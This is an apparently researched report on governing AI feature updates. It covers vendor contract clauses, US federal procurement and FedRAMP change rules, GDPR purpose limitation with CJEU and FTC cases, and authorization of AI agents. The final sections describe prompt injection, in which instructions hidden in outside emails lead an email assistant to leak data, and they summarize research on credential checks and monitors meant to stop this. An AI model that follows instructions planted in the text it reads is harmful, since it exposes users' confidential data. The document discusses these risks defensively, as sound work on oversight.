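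The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened a case in June. It suspects that Microsoft gave customers the information in fragments and put them on the more expensive plan by default. It is also considering whether this was an "aggressive" practice, one that unduly restricts a consumer's freedom to choose. *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles* (Calatayud, 2026) reports that Microsoft has said it will cooperate.

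### Clauses for organizations

The ACCC's case covers only home plans, and Article 19 protects only consumers, so a hospital or retailer has to get most of its protection from the contract. Marks & Clerk suggest the first four clauses below, among others, for dealing with AI features that vendors add to existing products. Customers who handle confidential data often ask for the last one.

| Clause | What the customer gains | How it can fail |
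|---|---|---|
| Written notice, a fixed time in advance | Time to test the change against the baseline | The vendor decides that a new model isn't a new "feature" |
| New AI features off by default | Nothing starts until someone decides to start it | The feature has no separate switch, or a later update resets it |
| Right to disable a feature without breaching the contract | The customer keeps the rest of the product | The vendor stops supporting the product without the feature |
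| Right to terminate | A way out, and some bargaining power | The customer can't move to another product in time |
| No training on customer data | Letters and records stay out of the vendor's models | The ban omits subcontractors, or allows "service improvement" |

A customer that can win only one of the first four should probably ask for features to be off by default, which works even if nobody reads the vendor's emails. Notice alone may only tell the hospital about a change it can't stop, and termination is a drastic response to one unwanted feature. The hospital also needs the training ban, because the vendor could keep copying letters into a training set even with the urgency ranking switched off.

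The definition of an "AI feature" matters as much as the clause. A vendor that replaces the model behind the referral tool could say in good faith that it has added no feature. A better trigger would cover any change to the underlying model, and any change that lets the product produce a new kind of output, use new data, send data to another company or act without a person's confirmation. Model changes will produce many notices, so the contract could require only a short entry with test results for routine replacements.

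The right to refuse also needs a time limit that the vendor can meet. If the tool runs on another company's model, the vendor can't keep offering the old version after that company retires the model. The vendor could more realistically promise to support the approved version for twelve months, or until the model's retirement date if that comes first, than promise open-ended support. If the customer rejects the replacement, it should be able to end the contract and get a refund of prepaid fees.

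Another risk is a pop-up that asks users to accept new terms. A booking clerk may click "agree" to get back to the referral inbox. Whether that click binds the hospital depends on whether the clerk had actual or apparent authority to accept the terms. To avoid that dispute, the contract can say that only a signed amendment changes its terms and that online terms have no effect where they conflict with it.

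Many customers can't negotiate any of this. Marks & Clerk advise them to use at least the business version of the vendor's standard terms, and to look for an administrator setting or zero-retention option with the same practical effect. An administrator setting is weaker than a contractual right, because the vendor can usually remove it. If a gap remains, the customer should record that it knowingly accepted the risk. It should also check which features would make it leave and whether it could leave at short notice.

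### What US federal purchasing rules require

Federal agencies have more bargaining power than most customers. In Memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells them what to put in AI contracts. The contracts must bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data, or outputs produced from it, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The ban continues permanently after the contract ends. OMB also wants contracts to require vendors to notify agencies before integrating new AI features or components, and to protect agencies from becoming dependent on one vendor.

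The memorandum applies to new purchases from about October 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. But it excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. An office suite that gains an assistant could fall outside the rules, even though it is a typical case of an approved system gaining new AI capabilities. An agency can still ask for the same clauses.

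The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, published a draft AI clause in March 2026. The draft would bar vendors from using government data to train or improve AI models for other customers, and it would override conflicting commercial terms. The clause applies only if it is in the contract, so the agency and vendor need to check which version, if any, theirs contains.

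Under a clause GSA adopted in 2018, a vendor can change its standard terms without the government's agreement only if the change isn't material. A change is material if it raises the government's prices, lowers the level of service, significantly changes the government's rights or duties, or limits another right the government has under the contract. The clause would cover new terms that let a vendor train on agency data, but not a free AI function added without changing the terms, so the agency also needs the clauses on notice and default settings.

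## Checking whether personal data may be used for the new capability

A company and its vendor can agree to add an AI function, but the people whose emails and phone calls it will process haven't signed their contract. In Europe, those people's main protection is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its purpose limitation rule, Article 5(1)(b), requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from later using it in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The purpose at the time of collection is therefore part of the baseline, and a new capability can go beyond that purpose even if the contract allows it.

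Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data for a controller and follows its instructions. With ordinary business software, the customer is usually the controller and the vendor is its processor.

### When the purpose counts as new

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a simple case of reuse. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server fault in April 2018 and copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed data on about 322,000 people and told the company. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forint (about €248,000), and Digi challenged the fine in court.

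In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the CJEU said that anything an organization does with data after collecting it, including copying it, is "further processing". But the organization has to consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one only if the two differ. Digi had collected the data to sign up and serve subscribers. Testing and fixing errors was closely linked to that purpose, because a faulty database could disrupt the service customers were paying for. The CJEU left the final decision to the Hungarian court, but it clearly thought customers could expect this sort of use.

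However, the GDPR also limits how long an organization may store personal data. The CJEU ruled that an organization may not keep a test copy after the tests end, even if it simply forgot to delete the copy, as Digi had.

Vendors often test a new model on copies of real customer records. The Digi ruling supports this when the vendor is repairing the existing service and deletes the copy afterwards. It gives much less support when the vendor is building a new product, because customers don't need that product to get the existing service.

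### The compatibility test

If the purpose is new, the controller can ask people to consent to it or rely on a law that specifically allows it. Otherwise it has to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which lists five factors. The fullest explanation of these factors is in *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), which predates the GDPR. It was written by the Article 29 Working Party, the body that then brought together the EU's data protection authorities. The Working Party urged lawmakers to include its factors in the GDPR, and they largely did.

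The controller first looks at the link between the old purpose and the new one, judging by substance more than wording. The Working Party gives the example of an online shop that delivers a box of organic vegetables every week. Using the customer's address for each delivery obviously fits the original purpose. Emailing the customer personalized offers for dairy products, or passing their details to a nearby organic butcher, needs more thought. Secretly giving bigger discounts to Windows users than to Apple users is almost certainly incompatible with the original purpose.

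The context in which the data was collected matters because it affects what people reasonably expect. A patient expects more confidentiality from a doctor than from a shop. The balance of power also matters. The test is stricter if people had little real choice about handing over the data or would find it hard to switch to another company.

The nature of the data can limit the options further. The law specifically mentions health, ethnic origin and criminal convictions, and the Working Party adds location data and the content of communications. Customer-service messages are communications, and many contain unrequested health details.

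The controller then considers the good and bad consequences for the people concerned. These include decisions that other companies might make about them and the distress of losing control over their personal information. Uncertain consequences count against the new use, which is a problem for AI functions whose effects nobody has measured.

Finally, safeguards can make up for weaknesses elsewhere. The controller might replace names with codes, keep the data away from anyone who makes decisions about individuals, or let people opt out.

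The law doesn't specify how much weight each factor carries. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* suggests that satisfying one may be enough. That seems too generous, because the CJEU told the Hungarian court to consider all the circumstances and said the criteria reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link". Encrypting the database, for example, wouldn't make selling customers' complaints to an insurer compatible with the original purpose.

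According to the GDPR's preamble, a controller that passes the test needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the collection. If it fails, it can't justify the new use just by claiming a legitimate interest in it.

### Data that people gave by consent

Consent under the GDPR is for "one or more specific purposes". If a customer agrees that a company may record a call to train new staff, that consent doesn't cover using the recording to train a language model, even though the company might call both "training".

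Article 6(4) makes the compatibility test unnecessary if people consent to the new use, but it doesn't rule out the test for data originally collected by consent. A controller could therefore argue that its new purpose is close enough to the old one to proceed without asking for consent again. Guidance that the EU authorities issued in 2020 is stricter. It requires the controller to get additional consent for the additional purpose, unless another legal basis suits the situation better.

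The stricter line makes more sense because people can withdraw consent at any time, and that right would mean little if the company could carry on with a "compatible" use they had never agreed to. A company that relied on consent should therefore generally expect to ask again and name the new purpose. Its baseline record should show the legal basis for each set of data, because one archive may contain call recordings kept by consent and emails needed to perform a contract.

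### Notice and the risk assessment

Under Article 13(3), a controller that plans to use data for a new purpose must first tell people what the purpose is and give any other relevant information, such as how long it will keep the data and how they can object. Article 14 has a similar rule for data that came from someone else. Customer archives often include such data, such as an elderly man's details in a message his daughter sent about his account. Giving notice doesn't make a new purpose compatible with the original one.

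Article 35(11) requires a controller to review its data protection impact assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. This assessment is the written analysis that a controller must make before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. So if a new function reads more messages, draws new conclusions about people or sends text to another company, the controller should reopen the assessment even if it is sure that the purpose is the same.

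### One archive and three updates

A hypothetical energy company keeps five years of emails, chats and call recordings in a vendor's customer-service platform. The company tells customers in its privacy notice that it uses these records to answer questions and resolve complaints. In the records, some customers say they can't pay their bills, and others say they depend on medical equipment at home. The vendor then offers three AI updates.

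| Update | Is the purpose new? | Is the data new? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better search for the same staff | No | Same messages, plus an index built from them | The energy company |
| Inferring customers' emotions | Depends on what the company does with the result | Yes, a label for each customer | The energy company |
| Training the vendor's own model | Yes | Same messages, but the model may retain parts of them | The vendor |

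The new search matches meaning instead of exact words, so a clerk who types "bill doubled after moving house" finds similar complaints that are worded differently. The clerks are still answering questions and resolving complaints, so the compatibility test doesn't apply under the Digi ruling.

The energy company still has to check deletion, outside processing and access permissions. The search index is another store of personal data, so when the company deletes a customer's messages, it has to delete the matching index entries too. The vendor needs the energy company's authorization to use an outside AI firm to process the text. The new search must also keep the existing access permissions. If complaints staff can now see notes that only the debt team could open before, the users of that data have changed, regardless of how the release notes describe the update.

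**Emotion inference** labels each customer as calm, angry or distressed, based on tone of voice or choice of words. If the company keeps the labels only for the length of the call and uses them to route angry callers to experienced clerks, it can argue that it is still resolving complaints. If it stores the labels and uses them to predict who will switch supplier, the purpose has become sales.

The sales version does badly on most of the five factors. Customers called about a bill, and few would expect the company to record how upset they sounded. They couldn't easily have avoided calling, either. A label like "distressed" may hint at illness, and the CJEU held in a separate 2022 case that data revealing sensitive facts indirectly gets the same special protection as data revealing them directly. The consequences might include worse offers for people who seem unlikely to leave. Safeguards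 could make a more modest version acceptable, such as a monthly count of angry calls with no names attached. But the Working Party thought that predicting individual customers' behavior and attitudes would "almost always" require opt-in consent, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

The labels will also often be wrong. Suppose 50 callers in every 1,000 are angry, and the software flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. It will flag 40 angry callers and 95 who aren't angry, so about 70% of the "angry" labels will be false. That may not matter much if the only result is that the caller gets a more experienced clerk, but it matters a great deal if the label stays on the customer's file.

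In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority announced a fine of 250 million forint (about €670,000) against a bank that had used AI to analyze recorded customer-service calls. The software looked for keywords and signs of emotion, and the bank used the results to decide whom to call back. The bank hadn't properly told callers about the voice analysis. It had identified a high risk in its own impact assessment but offered no real solution. Call recordings also contain the clerks' voices, so a company that scored those for emotion could fall under the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work.

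**Training the vendor's model.** In the third update, the vendor uses the archives of all its customers to improve a model it sells to everyone. This purpose is new. The energy company's customers wrote in for help with their own accounts, and most have probably never heard of the vendor.

The vendor's legal position also changes when it decides to train its own model, because it is no longer just following the energy company's instructions. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules by itself deciding the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. This applies even if the contract calls the vendor a "processor", because its role depends on what it does. As a controller, the vendor needs its own legal basis, and it must inform people it has never dealt with and handle their objections and deletion requests.

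If the energy company lets the vendor have the messages for this purpose, it has to justify handing them over, and the vendor has to justify the training. If the energy company instead asks the vendor to train a private model that only the company's own clerks will use, the vendor can remain a processor, but the energy company still has to check that the training fits the original purpose.

### What a vendor would have to show

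A vendor that trains on customer data will usually rely on legitimate interests, a legal basis that doesn't require consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, explains how regulators should assess that claim for AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

The vendor's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. The processing must also be necessary, so if a model that involves no personal data would work as well, the vendor has to choose that model. The last step is a balancing test between the vendor's interest and the rights of the people whose data is involved.

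The balancing test depends largely on what people reasonably expect. The EDPB says a mention in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean that people can expect their data to end up in a model. It also considers it relevant whether the processing affects only the service a person receives or changes the service for all customers, which is the difference between a private model and the vendor's general one. In a footnote, it quotes the CJEU, which doubted in a 2023 case about Meta that "product improvement" could outweigh users' rights when the processing was so extensive and unexpected.

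The vendor can improve its chances by doing more than the law requires. It could replace names and addresses with invented ones before training. It could also wait a while between assembling the dataset and using it, so that people have time to object, and let anyone opt out without giving a reason.

Some vendors will answer that the finished model contains no personal data. The EDPB accepts this only if the chance of extracting someone's data from the model, or of getting it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Free text is hard to anonymize because a message with the name removed may still identify the writer, for example by saying that she is the head teacher of a village school and that her husband died in March. Even if the finished model is anonymous, the vendor still processed personal data to train it.

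An organization could also argue that training is research or statistics, which the GDPR treats as compatible with the original purpose if the right safeguards are in place. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that statistical purposes can be commercial. But it said the provision isn't a general authorization, and that the safeguards should stop anyone using the data for decisions about particular people. A support chatbot that might repeat details from somebody's old complaint would be unlikely to qualify.

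If a vendor trains a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to delete the unlawful part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible and the order would be proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. The EDPB also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check appropriately whether the developer trained it unlawfully, at least if the model still contains personal data. So even if the energy company refuses to share its own archive, it may still have to ask where the vendor got the rest of its training data.

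### Recent rulings and reforms

Courts have so far said little about training AI on existing users' data. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer association's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The judges accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, partly because the posts were already public and users could object.

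The ruling is encouraging for social networks, but it doesn't help the energy company's vendor much. It came in emergency proceedings, without a full trial. Meta also had a direct relationship with its users and could notify them itself. And customers who email an energy supplier about a late payment aren't making their messages public.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since rewritten the country's version of the compatibility test. It keeps similar factors and adds a list of purposes that count as compatible, such as responding to an emergency, detecting crime or protecting vulnerable people. Improving a vendor's product isn't on the list. The Act also settles most of the argument about consent. If a controller collected data by consent, a new purpose generally needs new consent, with a few narrow exceptions.

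In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, but the proposal doesn't appear to have become law yet. It would state explicitly that developers can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to the balancing test and an unconditional right to object. It would also make it easier to treat commercial work as scientific research. The AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026 came from the same package but is a separate law.

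Even if the EU adopts the GDPR proposal, the five compatibility factors will stay. A vendor would have a clearer legal basis for training, but the energy company would still need to explain why it should send messages about gas bills to the vendor.

### The American approach

The United States has no general federal law on purpose limitation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its power to stop "unfair or deceptive" business practices, so it usually judges a new use of data against what the company told its customers.

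An early case involved Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. Its privacy policy promised not to rent out customers' information without their explicit consent. The company rented the information anyway, then changed the policy to allow this and applied the new version to data it already held. In 2004 the FTC charged that the retroactive change was unfair in itself, and the company settled. The FTC made a similar complaint in 2023 against 1Health, a genetic testing company.

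The FTC applied the same reasoning to AI in *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a post on its technology blog. It warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using customers' data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) notes that the agency cited Gateway Learning as a precedent. Updating a privacy policy may therefore not be enough notice on its own, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2024).

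The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) goes further, reading the FTC's position as a firm rule that retroactive material changes need affirmative consent. It also distinguishes the two legal theories, under which failing to get consent is "unfair" and breaking a promise to tell customers about material changes is "deceptive". The blog post isn't binding law, though, and most of these cases end in settlements, so courts have rarely tested the theory.

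Later enforcement has been mixed. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. According to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share data only with certain parties, such as service providers and business partners. The FTC alleged that OkCupid nevertheless gave the photos, demographic details and locations of millions of users to Clarifai, an AI company that it had no business relationship with. The FTC announced that the settlement bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy policies.

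OkCupid wasn't fined for the transfer, which dated from 2014. Clarifai, which the FTC hadn't accused of wrongdoing, deleted about three million photos and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. But OkCupid allegedly broke a promise that was still in force, so the case doesn't show what the FTC would now do about a promise that a company had quietly rewritten.

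Twitter's case is closer to European purpose limitation. In 2022 it paid $150 million and accepted an FTC order on its privacy practices, after the government alleged that it had collected phone numbers and email addresses for account security and then used them to target advertising. In May 2026 the company, now called X, asked the FTC to set aside or modify that order. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the request (Budington, 2026, *EFF and Allies*). Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reports that X says the order blocks its AI work, although its Grok model already trains on American users' posts by default.

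An American company has much more freedom to use personal data for a new capability if it promised little at the start. If its first privacy policy said that it might use messages "to develop new products", the FTC may have no broken promise to pursue.

### Does a broad purpose defeat the rule?

European companies also write broad purposes, so critics can reasonably ask whether purpose limitation ever prevents any use of data. If the energy company states in its notice that it uses messages "to improve our services", search, emotion labels and model training all seem to fit that purpose.

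Under the GDPR, the purpose for using personal data must be specific. The Article 29 Working Party said it must be detailed enough to show which kinds of processing it includes and which it doesn't. It said that "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" usually aren't specific enough without more detail. For AI development, the EDPB says regulators should expect some detail about the type of model and its expected functions.

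Stating a vague purpose doesn't give a company permission to use the data for everything. The Working Party says that when a purpose is vague, regulators should reconstruct the real one from the facts and from what people reasonably understood. For the energy company, that would probably be answering questions and resolving complaints, however broad its notice was. The vague wording may leave the company worse off than a precise notice would, because the company can't point to any clear statement that covers the new function.

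This is a good answer in principle, but no one reconstructs anything until someone complains or a regulator investigates. The Working Party also allows an overall purpose to cover several related operations and accepts simple wording in clear cases, so companies can legitimately state their purposes in somewhat general terms. The Hungarian bank case shows that the rules can be enforced, but it involved voice analysis that customers didn't know about and an impact assessment that had already identified the danger. Many companies with vaguer notices and less striking software will never hear from a regulator.

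A deployer can quickly test its notice by trying to name three uses of the data that the stated purpose rules out. If it can't, the purpose is probably too vague to support the new function.

### A stronger tool for the same purpose

A precise purpose doesn't solve every problem. Suppose the energy company adds a fourth function, which condenses a customer's whole history into a short profile for the clerk before each call. The clerk might read that the customer has paid late three times, lost a parent in 2022 and tends to accept the first offer of compensation. The company uses the profile only to answer questions and resolve complaints, and clerks could always have read the same messages.

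Staff would never have read five years of emails before answering the phone, because they didn't have time. The old system protected customers partly by being slow. The new one removes that protection without changing the purpose. The CJEU says compatibility becomes an issue only when purposes differ, so the company never has to apply the five factors for assessing compatibility.

The Working Party partly recognized this problem in a footnote to its 2013 opinion. It mentioned data that organizations use "for the same purposes but in novel ways", beyond what people originally expected, and suggested extra safeguards such as informed consent. But the footnote isn't binding, and the later Digi ruling makes it hard to insist on the full test.

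Other parts of the GDPR cover some of the gap. The company may use only the data it needs, so it should ask whether a clerk handling a meter reading needs to know about a bereavement. It has to treat people fairly, and it should review its impact assessment because the risk has changed. If it relies on legitimate interests, it should repeat the balancing test, because the EDPB wants people's expectations judged in light of the model's specific capabilities.

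The company makes all of these judgments itself and might never ask the customer. It can make them easier by recording in its baseline not only the purpose but also how far back the software reads, what it infers, and who sees the result. The profile function would change all three. A sensible company might limit the profile to the current complaint and the past few months, and leave out the bereavement unless the customer brings it up.

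## Checking security authorization and the powers of AI agents

The energy company can reassess a new function without outside sign-off on the result. In a US federal agency, a named official has to sign the system's authorization to operate and accept the remaining risk.

The official bases the authorization decision on a file that describes the system, its boundary and its controls. The file also contains an assessor's report on how well the controls work and a list of known weaknesses, with dates for fixing them. The agency can use this file as a ready-made security baseline. The official can refuse authorization, set conditions or add an expiry date.

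Agencies traditionally repeated this exercise about every three years, which suited systems that changed slowly. Under ongoing authorization, the approval has no fixed end date. The official reviews monitoring results on a schedule, or sooner after an event such as a breach or a significant change. A review prompted by a change can focus on the affected controls and reuse earlier results for the rest.

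*Significant Changes*, a page from FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services, gives NIST's definition of a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". "Likely" is harder to meet than the "could" in the FDA's rule for medical devices. The definition also covers only security and privacy, so an update that made an office assistant's summaries less accurate might not count.

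### FedRAMP's categories of change

FedRAMP assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can rely on the result, though each agency's official still decides whether to accept the risk of using it. In February, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that cloud companies would no longer need the government's permission to improve their services and could notify their government customers instead.

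FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the current rules. Existing services must follow them from 1 January 2027, but services on FedRAMP's older "Rev5" track have a grace period until 1 June.

| Category | Typical change | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal patches, extra server capacity | Send no formal notice |
| Adaptive | A larger feature improvement, a like-for-like database swap | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
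| Transformative | Replacing the company that hosts the service | Notify customers 30 business days before starting and again 10 days before, then within 5 days of finishing and within 5 days of completing the checks |
| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different FedRAMP class | Get a new assessment |

In an emergency, a provider can make a significant change first and send the notices afterwards. FedRAMP can require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval before making changes.

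Otherwise an agency is notified of a change but cannot block it. If its official objects to a transformative change, the agency has about six weeks to turn the feature off, add its own controls or stop using the service. An adaptive change may have been live for two weeks before the agency hears of it.

The provider also chooses each change's category. It has to explain its choice in each notice and attach its impact analysis, so an agency can dispute an "adaptive" label. But the provider sends no notice for a change it calls routine, so the agency has nothing to dispute. The provider must keep a record of that decision, and FedRAMP can ask to see it.

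In FedRAMP's examples, adding models to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it doesn't expose federal data to new services. Adding an AI capability is transformative if it affects federal data differently than before, for instance by training on the data or bringing in another company's service.

Both examples depend on where the data goes, not on what the AI can do with it. Switching an approved assistant to a much more capable model would therefore normally count as an adaptive change. But FedRAMP's general tests for a transformative change include whether it alters the service's risk profile. Giving an assistant the power to send messages or delete files should meet that test, even if no data goes anywhere new. A draft FedRAMP published in 2025 supports this reading, because it limited adaptive changes to those that adjust existing components or functions.

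### When the permissions stay the same

An AI agent is a system in which a model plans a task and uses tools to carry it out. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between an agent's competence, affordance and authority. Competence is what the agent can work out or plan. Affordance is what its software lets it attempt, such as opening a file. Authority is what the surrounding system allows it to do on the user's behalf. An update can change any of these without changing the others.

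Permissions usually describe little more than actions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an ordinary permission to send email doesn't specify the task, the recipient or the content. A clumsy agent and a very capable one can hold the same permission.

### An email assistant gets three updates

Suppose an agency approves an assistant that reads an employee's inbox and summarizes it for that employee. Over the next year it gets a better model, a tool for sending email and access to the payment system.

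| Update | Change in ability | Change in permission | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | Connects details across years of messages | None | Reveals private facts that no single message states |
| Sending tool | Can deliver messages as well as write them | New, unless the old credential already allowed sending | Leaks data or makes promises in the employee's name |
| Payment access | Can spend the agency's money | New | Pays the wrong person or a false invoice |

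With the better model, the assistant might combine a sick note, a declined meeting and a question about leave, and tell the employee that a colleague is probably pregnant. As with the energy company's customer profiles, the assistant uses only messages the employee could already read. The agency should rerun its tests and review its privacy assessment. It probably doesn't need a new authorization, as long as the assistant still reads the same inbox and reports only to the same person.

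The sending tool is a bigger change. If the agency originally issued a credential for the whole mailbox, the assistant may have had permission to send all along but lacked a tool for it. In that case, the update would not change the permission list. A user could cause a similar shift without an update by telling an assistant that has only drafted replies to start sending them. Zhang and Zhang list the move from drafting to sending among the changes that can make an old approval out of date.

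An inbox also contains text written by outsiders, and language models sometimes follow instructions in such text as if they came from the user. When the assistant could only read email, a malicious message could do little more than distort a summary. Once the assistant can also send email, the same message might lead it to disclose confidential data. Reading and sending may each be acceptable alone, but together they create a risk that the official never accepted, so the agency needs a new authorization.

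Surapani and colleagues would also require a fresh check whenever an agent tries to send or change something after reading untrusted material. This assistant would need a check on nearly every message it sends, because most of its work starts with reading the inbox. That makes it somewhat less convenient, but the tradeoff is reasonable for mail going outside the agency.

An agent that gains access to payments needs a new authorization, because a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. Surapani and colleagues call the gradual gain of tools "tool-set drift", as when an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email, files or payments. They want the agent re-approved or its permissions narrowed when someone adds a tool, and they want a person to approve each payment or external message. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already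 supports part of this by letting an agent start with narrow access and request more when an operation needs it.

Each payment also has to be traceable to the person who asked for it, regardless of who is legally responsible for the agent's mistakes. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

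If the agency connects the payment system itself, the cloud provider has changed nothing and has no reason to send a FedRAMP notice. The agency has to catch the change through its own authorization process. It should also check what the new tool can create. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that a call to an existing tool can create a new account or credential while the tool list stays the same. If the payment tool can issue new logins, the assistant could gain access that nobody reviewed and that remains after the task ends.

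### Tying credentials to a configuration

In September 2026, Surapani and colleagues suggested making an agent's credentials depend on its exact configuration. It would work like this:

1. At approval, the agency records the model's identifier, the agent's standing instructions, its tools and its stored memory.
2. Software turns the record into a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the record changes.
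3. The agency issues a credential that works only with that hash.
4. When the agent tries to use the credential, a checkpoint computes the hash again. If the two differ, the credential stops working until someone authorizes the new configuration.

All three updates to the email assistant would trigger a new authorization, including the better model, which a comparison of permissions would miss. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues offer the idea as a direction for research, but they didn't build or test it.

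*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a certificate that names the agent's model and contains a hash of its tools. The agent keeps its access only while the current hash matches the approved one. The hash covers the code of open-source tools but only the public description of closed-source tools, so a vendor could change how a closed-source tool works without changing the hash. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) presents a prototype that links each request to the exact tool description the model saw and rejects the request if the two don't match.

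In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a prototype that checks an agent's model, tools and instructions before it runs. They simulated a network of organizations whose agents work together, then attacked it in 14 ways, with up to 75 trials of each. Adding the configuration check raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% for secretly replaced models, from 81% to 100% for tampered tools, and from 27% to 100% for altered instructions. With all the prototype's defenses on, agents completed 92% of normal tasks, compared with 91% without them.

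These are good results for a narrow problem. The agents ran on small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini. Every configuration change in the attack tests was malicious, so the results don't show how often the check would interrupt an agent after a legitimate update. The released version also relies on accurate reports of the agent's configuration from the computer running it.

The prototype didn't help against instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. It stopped 51% of those attacks with all defenses off and 52% with all of them on. A matching configuration shows that the approved assistant is running, but instructions hidden in an email can still mislead that assistant.

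### Changes that alter effective authority

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, starts from what an agent may do rather than how it is configured. An agent's effective authority is what it may do now, given the evidence that still applies to it. That authority can shrink or grow, but never above a ceiling set by the person or organization the agent works for.

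In this November 2026 paper, a change is "authorization-relevant" if it could affect that evidence, the rules or the approval of a particular action. It is "authority-material" only if re-evaluation changes what the agent may do.

Suppose the agency lets the email assistant send messages because tests showed that its model rarely chose the wrong recipient. Those tests don't cover a new model, so replacing the model is authorization-relevant. If the new model does equally well in new tests, the assistant keeps its authority and the change isn't authority-material. If nobody has tested the new model, the agency's policy might limit the assistant to drafting, which would make the change authority-material.

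A change can also stop one action without altering the agent's general authority. Shajari describes a trading agent that may place orders of up to $10,000. The compliance team clears an $8,000 order, then withdraws the clearance. That order can't go ahead, although the agent's limit is still $10,000.

An agent's authority can shrink even when the agent stays the same. If markets become far more volatile than they were during testing, the test results may no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. The system might then reduce the agent's limits or require a person's approval. A wave of fraudulent invoices could justify the same restrictions on the email assistant.

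Shajari also covers actions waiting in a queue. The system numbers each version of the agent's authority. If it approves an order under version 41 and the agent's authority then shrinks, creating version 42, the system must reject the waiting order and decide again. Without this check, an agent could keep spending under its old limits.

Shajari built a prototype and tested it on scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests included cases where the prototype had to reduce or restore authority, ignore irrelevant changes and reject outdated orders. Shajari says the results support this implementation but don't establish that the approach works in other fields. The prototype doesn't yet include the mechanism for cancelling an approved order when only its clearance changes.

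### Strict matching or judgment

With strict matching, nobody has to decide whether a change is important, so nobody can get that decision wrong or bend it to suit a release date. But correcting a spelling mistake in the assistant's instructions triggers a new approval request, just as adding a payment tool does. If the vendor makes 52 small updates a year and only two of them matter, the official still gets 52 requests and may well be approving them unread within months. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests also push people toward broad "remember my approval" permissions, which would defeat the purpose of strict matching.

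Memory is especially hard to handle. If the hash includes it, an assistant that remembers something from each email will need constant re-approval. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* avoids this by leaving memories and preferences out of the hash. But Zhang and Zhang point out that stored content can become a lasting rule that steers later actions, so a hash that leaves it out can miss changes that affect what the assistant does. For an assistant that can make payments, the agency may do better to turn off long-term memory.

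Judging whether a change is significant avoids most pointless requests, but it only works if someone has recorded what each permission depends on. If nobody noted that the permission to send relied on tests of the old model, replacing that model won't trigger a review. Shajari acknowledges that finding missing dependencies and detecting unknown changes are still research problems. Another problem is that FedRAMP's rules leave the judgment to the provider, which usually wants to release its update.

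Zhang and Zhang's model combines the two approaches. Each approval lists the kinds of change it will survive, much like an FDA change control plan, and any other kind suspends it. The approval also has a fixed ceiling:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means "the part that both have in common". If the assistant's manager proposes payments of up to $5,000 and the ceiling is $1,000, the assistant can pay up to $1,000. Good test results can justify giving the assistant more authority within the ceiling, but only a new approval can raise the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't exceed the ceiling if every action passes through a monitor that the agent can't alter and that never underestimates an action's effects. An agency would still have to check that its own monitor meets those conditions.

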